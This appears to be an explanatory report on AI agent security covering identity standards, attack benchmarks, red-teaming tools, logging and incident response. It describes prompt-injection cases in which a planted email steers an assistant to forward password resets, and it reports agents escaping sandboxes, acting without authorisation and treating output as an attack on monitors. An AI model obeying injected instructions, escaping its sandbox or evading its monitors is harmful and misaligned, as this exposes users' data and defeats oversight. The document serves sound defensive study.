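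Most of these proposals are broadly compatible because they reuse OAuth, and several also use SPIFFE. Lombardo, who co-wrote the IETF draft and works at Amazon's cloud business, argues that the industry has an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. Changes in products give this some support. In March, the OpenID Foundation complained that the main model providers still required API keys for direct access. By July, according to Lombardo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake let software connect with a workload identity instead.

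Implementations and drafts agree less on the details. A chair of the IETF group noted in July that three existing implementations of this kind of connection differed. The draft identifies the agent as a token's client, while a follow-on proposal for transaction tokens uses the act claim, so a tool has to know where to look for the agent's identity. Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), combines OAuth extensions and covers chains of several agents. Engineers also disagree about whether every agent is a workload. One participant in the July meeting doubted that an agent with only a client ID and a secret should count as one.

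These differences matter little inside a single company, where one team can choose the token format and run the authorisation server. That team could build the offsite chain today with existing standards. Between companies, a service that receives a token has to decide whether to trust the organisation that issued it and the agents it lists. OpenID Federation is one way to do this, and the IETF draft relies on another set of OAuth extensions. The two could work together, but nobody has yet agreed on a common profile that every supplier would have to follow.

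## Testing, monitoring and incident response

After setting an agent's permissions and issuing its tokens, a company still has to find out whether these limits work under attack. Testing before release can show this only in part because no test covers every attack. The company therefore also needs records of what the agent does in use and a plan for responding when the agent causes harm.

### How an agent benchmark works

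An agent security benchmark is a set of simulated tasks with attacks planted in them. AgentDojo set the pattern in 2024. For the email assistant, a test case in the same style would run like this:

1. The benchmark fills a simulated inbox with known emails and gives the agent tools to search and send mail.
2. The user's task is to summarise the decisions about the offsite and send them to Priya.
3. One email contains an instruction to forward the password resets to an outside address.
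4. The agent runs until it finishes or reaches a limit on steps.
5. Ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox. It checks whether Priya received the summary and, separately, whether the outside address received a password reset.

The first check measures the agent's usefulness, or utility, and the second measures the attack success rate. Both are needed because an agent that does nothing resists every attack but completes no tasks. Running the same task without the hostile email measures utility when there is no attack. AgentDojo combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases in simulated email, banking, travel and office systems.

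*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares AgentDojo with ten other benchmarks. AgentDojo's successors include Agent Security Bench and AgentHarm from 2025, and AgentLAB, TAMAS, MCP Security Bench and MCPTox from 2026.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Hostile text in tool results | 629 attack cases |
| Agent Security Bench | Attacks on prompts, memory and planning | 400 attack tasks |
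| AgentHarm | Harmful requests from the user | 110 basic tasks, 440 with variations |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over long interactions | 644 attack cases |
| TAMAS | Attacks on groups of agents | 300 attack tasks |
| MCP Security Bench | Attacks at each stage of using an MCP tool | 2,000 attacks |
| MCPTox | Poisoned tool descriptions | 1,348 attack cases |

The newer benchmarks cover attacks that AgentDojo's short tasks leave out. AgentLAB, for example, plants a false memory in one phase and tests whether the agent acts on it in a later phase, similar to the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT. MCPTox uses tools from 45 live MCP servers instead of simulated ones. But ten of the eleven benchmarks test only single agents.

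### Why two tests of one assistant can disagree

Suppose several laboratories test the same email assistant, with the same model, on 100 cases each. The figures in this table are invented.

| Attacker | Attempts per case | Who the assistant can write to | Cases breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 1 | People in the address book | 0 |
| A stranger | 1 | Anyone | 4 |
| A stranger | 10 | Anyone | 18 |
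| A colleague who knows the user's request | 10 | People in the address book | 40 |

The first laboratory could truthfully report a failure rate of 0 per cent, and the last a rate of 40 per cent. The address-book rule stops the stranger completely, but the colleague is in the address book and can have the stolen emails sent to their own address. A customer who sees only these two figures can't tell whether the attacker, the number of attempts or the tools explain the difference.

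The laboratories may also differ on whether a blocked action counts as a successful attack. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of success: hostile text changes what the model writes, changes the agent's plan or chosen action, or causes verifiable unauthorised harm.

Published results show the same problem. In a test called AiTM, an attacker intercepts messages between agents and succeeds if the group gives altered answers to multiple-choice questions. In a second test, MAMA, one agent tries to extract invented personal data from another. Chains, in which each agent passes messages to the next, were particularly vulnerable in AiTM but generally leaked less than most other arrangements in MAMA. Baek and colleagues don't consider these results contradictory, because the attackers and the harms differ. Someone choosing an arrangement for a real system would have to decide which attack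 matters more.

### Threats with and without tests

Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and sorted the threats into 32 families. They then examined 22 studies in which researchers attacked a working agent and published some of their materials. Most of these test prompt injection, memory poisoning, attacks through tools, or jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety restrictions). Sixteen test single agents, and only seven test a defence.

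The studies contain much less about human oversight, shared infrastructure or attacks that persist across sessions. The survey's list of threats includes attacks that manipulate an approval prompt, escape a sandbox, steal an access token or arrive in a software update, but its summaries of the 22 studies mention none of these.

There is evidence that these threats are real, though. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes in July 2026, and most of the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment let a dangerous command through. The survey's closer analysis leaves out studies that published no materials. A threat with no studies in that analysis may still have been tested, but other researchers have little published material to build on.

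It is also unclear how many of the 22 studies anyone could repeat. All of them published attack prompts or similar materials, and 20 published code, but Baek and colleagues recorded what was available without trying to rerun it. Even with the code, a study may not be repeatable if a company changes or withdraws the model, or if an outside service changes its responses. Using live servers makes MCPTox more realistic, but those servers' responses may change.

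An agent's own state also affects whether an attack succeeds. The email assistant might resist an attack one day but not the next because its memory has gained one entry. Baek and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish model versions and settings, tool versions, permissions, the initial contents of memory and a full record of each run. They also want benchmarks to keep old versions, so that results stay comparable, and to add attackers who adapt to the defence.

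### Scanning and red-teaming with AI-Infra-Guard

Companies also need to test their own agents, which no public benchmark includes. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent that combines red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) with more conventional scanning. The tool uses a different method for each part of an agent system.

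| Part | Method | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Fixed rules identify AI software and its known flaws | Ordinary vulnerability scanning |
| MCP servers and skills | A model examines code, descriptions and instructions | Code review, extended to text that models read |
| Running agent | A model attacks the agent through conversation | Agent red-teaming |
| Model | At least 26 techniques disguise harmful requests, and a model judges the answers | Jailbreak testing |

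The infrastructure scan has more than 1,400 rules for over 75 AI components. It identifies a program from its responses on the network, then checks whether that version has a known flaw. This suits problems unrelated to the model's behaviour, such as the missing login check in Langflow. The main complication is that AI projects number their versions irregularly. One popular program uses build numbers such as b7824, and others offer only a version labelled "latest", so a standard scanner may compare versions wrongly. AI-Infra-Guard converts version numbers to a comparable form and separates flaws it has verified from those it has only inferred.

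Yang and colleagues use a model to review MCP servers against criteria written in plain language, because fixed rules cannot catch every malicious tool description. The model is vulnerable to prompt injection, since a malicious description could include an instruction to report no problems. They therefore treat everything the model reads as untrusted, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

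To test a running agent, the tool starts a conversation and tries gradually stronger attacks. Each message costs money, so the tool has rules for when to stop. It can confirm some leaks without relying on a model's judgement by checking replies for a canary token, a unique string that should never appear in them.

Yang and colleagues believe no other open-source framework covers all these parts. Other tools are narrower. UDora, one of the 22 studies in the survey, searches for text that hijacks an agent's reasoning, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a company using a hosted model doesn't have.

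If the infrastructure scan finds nothing, the company can be fairly confident that the flaws its rules cover are absent. A clean result from the test conversation is weaker evidence, because another attacker might still succeed with different wording.

### Reliability without an attacker

An assistant that deletes the wrong emails by itself can still get a perfect score for resisting attacks. The utility score may catch the mistake, but an average over many tasks doesn't show whether the agent will repeat it. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that reliability is a separate quantity that needs its own tests. The researchers divide it into four parts:

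- Consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: whether it copes with a reworded request, a changed data format or a service that fails.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail.
- Safety: how often it breaks defined limits, and how serious the results are.

They evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Repetition helps show whether failures are predictable. Suppose two assistants both succeed in 80 per cent of runs across ten tasks. The first always fails the same two tasks, so its owner can give those to a person. The second fails each task one time in five, at random. It has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of completing all ten, and its owner can't tell in advance which will go wrong.

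Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, because they had more ways to approach a task. These results suggest that accuracy can improve faster than reliability, but the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how reliable agents are in late 2026.

The Princeton researchers also call unreliability a security vulnerability. In their example, an airline's agent approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. A customer could exploit this by asking again. If each request has a 60 per cent chance of approval and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one approval in three requests is about 94 per cent (1 − 0.4^3). An injection test would not detect this because the request contains no injection.

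The airline's mistake was to let a model enforce the refund rule, which an ordinary program could apply the same way every time. The argument is stronger for decisions that no fixed rule covers, such as which old branches of a software project to delete. Princeton University recommends having ways to undo an agent's actions when it works unattended, since nobody will catch an error before it takes effect.

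### What a log has to record

To find out why the email assistant forwarded the password resets, an investigator needs more than the mail server's log. The record should include:

- the user's request, the system prompt and everything else the model read, with its source;
- the model's version and settings, and the contents of its memory;
- every tool call the model proposed, including any that a check refused;
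- the identity and permissions behind each call;
- what the receiving system did.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, guidance on agents that exceed their limits. According to National Law Review, it recommends time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that agents cannot access. The logs should let an investigator reconstruct the agent's tool calls and written reasoning. The guidance also advises developers to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on whatever monitors it, which matters when the monitor is another model.

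The guidance lists four layers to monitor: the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that this list omits identity, including access tokens and the permissions behind them. The objection is fair for a company that uses an agent hosted by someone else, because the supplier holds the record of the agent's reasoning and the company has to rely on logs from its own login, cloud and file systems. Those logs are also useful because the agent doesn't write them.

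Investigators may need the logs for months. The article reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many companies delete these logs after 90 days.

Agent logs have no mature common format. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Splunk, which sells monitoring software, and two research organisations told NIST that logging standards are underdeveloped. Existing security tools mainly record logins, network connections and programs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that these tools may miss prompt injections and changes in a model's behaviour, and asked for common formats for documenting incidents. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how its log-management guidance, SP 800-92,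 should cover agents, so an agreed format is still some way off.

Privacy makes a standard harder to write, because a complete record of what the email assistant read would contain the user's private mail, including the password resets. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new guidance with their privacy and data retention rules before an incident.

### Containing an agent

Security teams usually respond to an incident by isolating the affected computer, removing the cause and restoring the system. In a workshop abstract from NIST (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services calls this approach proven but argues that each phase needs rethinking for AI. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several online services, so the team also has to revoke the agent's credentials. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted containment to be based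 on an agent's permissions as well as its location.

The team would stop the email assistant's current task, revoke its tokens and pause other assistants that had received the same hostile email. The team would also search the email assistant's memory for planted entries.

The October guidance recommends that, before restarting an agent, the team check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. One successful replay proves little if the model behaves differently each time, so the team would need to repeat it, as the Princeton researchers do with their tasks. If the incident happened during training, the developer must also ensure that recovery doesn't reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect next time.

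### What counts as an incident

Under US law, a cybersecurity incident is an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or one that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law or policies on security and acceptable use. The first part of this definition fits an intruder better than an agent whose owner has given it access. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

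Their objection applies less to the second part of the definition, because an agent that breaks a written policy causes an incident even if its login is valid. The definition leaves a gap when an agent does damage that no policy prohibited, for example by deleting useful files after a vague request to tidy up.

Another definition, which CISA used in a 2024 exercise, also fits agents poorly. As quoted by SecurityWeek, it requires an event serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour, so it might not cover an assistant leaking emails while otherwise working normally.

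NIST, NSA and CISA define a separate category, the control incident, in which the agent is the source of the problem, not the target. The agent takes uninstructed actions that may breach explicit or implicit limits, such as hacking, unauthorised payments and movements of machinery. The guidance also defines a near-miss, in which a control incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not happen.

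The table applies the legal definition and the new category to four cases.

| Case | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email makes the assistant forward password resets | Yes | No, because an attacker directed it |
| An agent breaks into another company without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that its operator had prohibited | Yes, if it breaks a relevant policy | Yes |
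| An agent deletes useful files after a vague request | Doubtful | Only if it breached an implicit limit |

The TechRadar article criticises the new category for leaving out agents misled by prompt injection. The wording does exclude them, and a footnote in the guidance also excludes deliberately planted backdoors. But the first case is still a cybersecurity incident, because the stranger had no lawful authority to obtain the emails. The exclusion therefore affects which procedure a company follows more than whether it has to respond.

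Mixed cases are harder to classify. Suppose a hostile email tells an agent to obtain a file, and the agent breaks out of its sandbox to get it. The attacker chose the goal, but nobody told the agent to escape. The definition depends on whether someone directed "the action", and responders could reasonably disagree about whether that includes the escape. They would need to investigate both the email and the agent's tendency to break out.

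TechRadar also criticises the guidance for being written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, when the agents' victims are often outsiders. It counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The guidance calls for developers to notify those affected, but it includes few steps that victims can take themselves.

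NIST's planned revision of its incident-response guidance may address some of these gaps. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part could cover the file deletion even if the agent broke no rule. Both parts would probably cover the case of the agent that escaped its sandbox to follow a hostile email.
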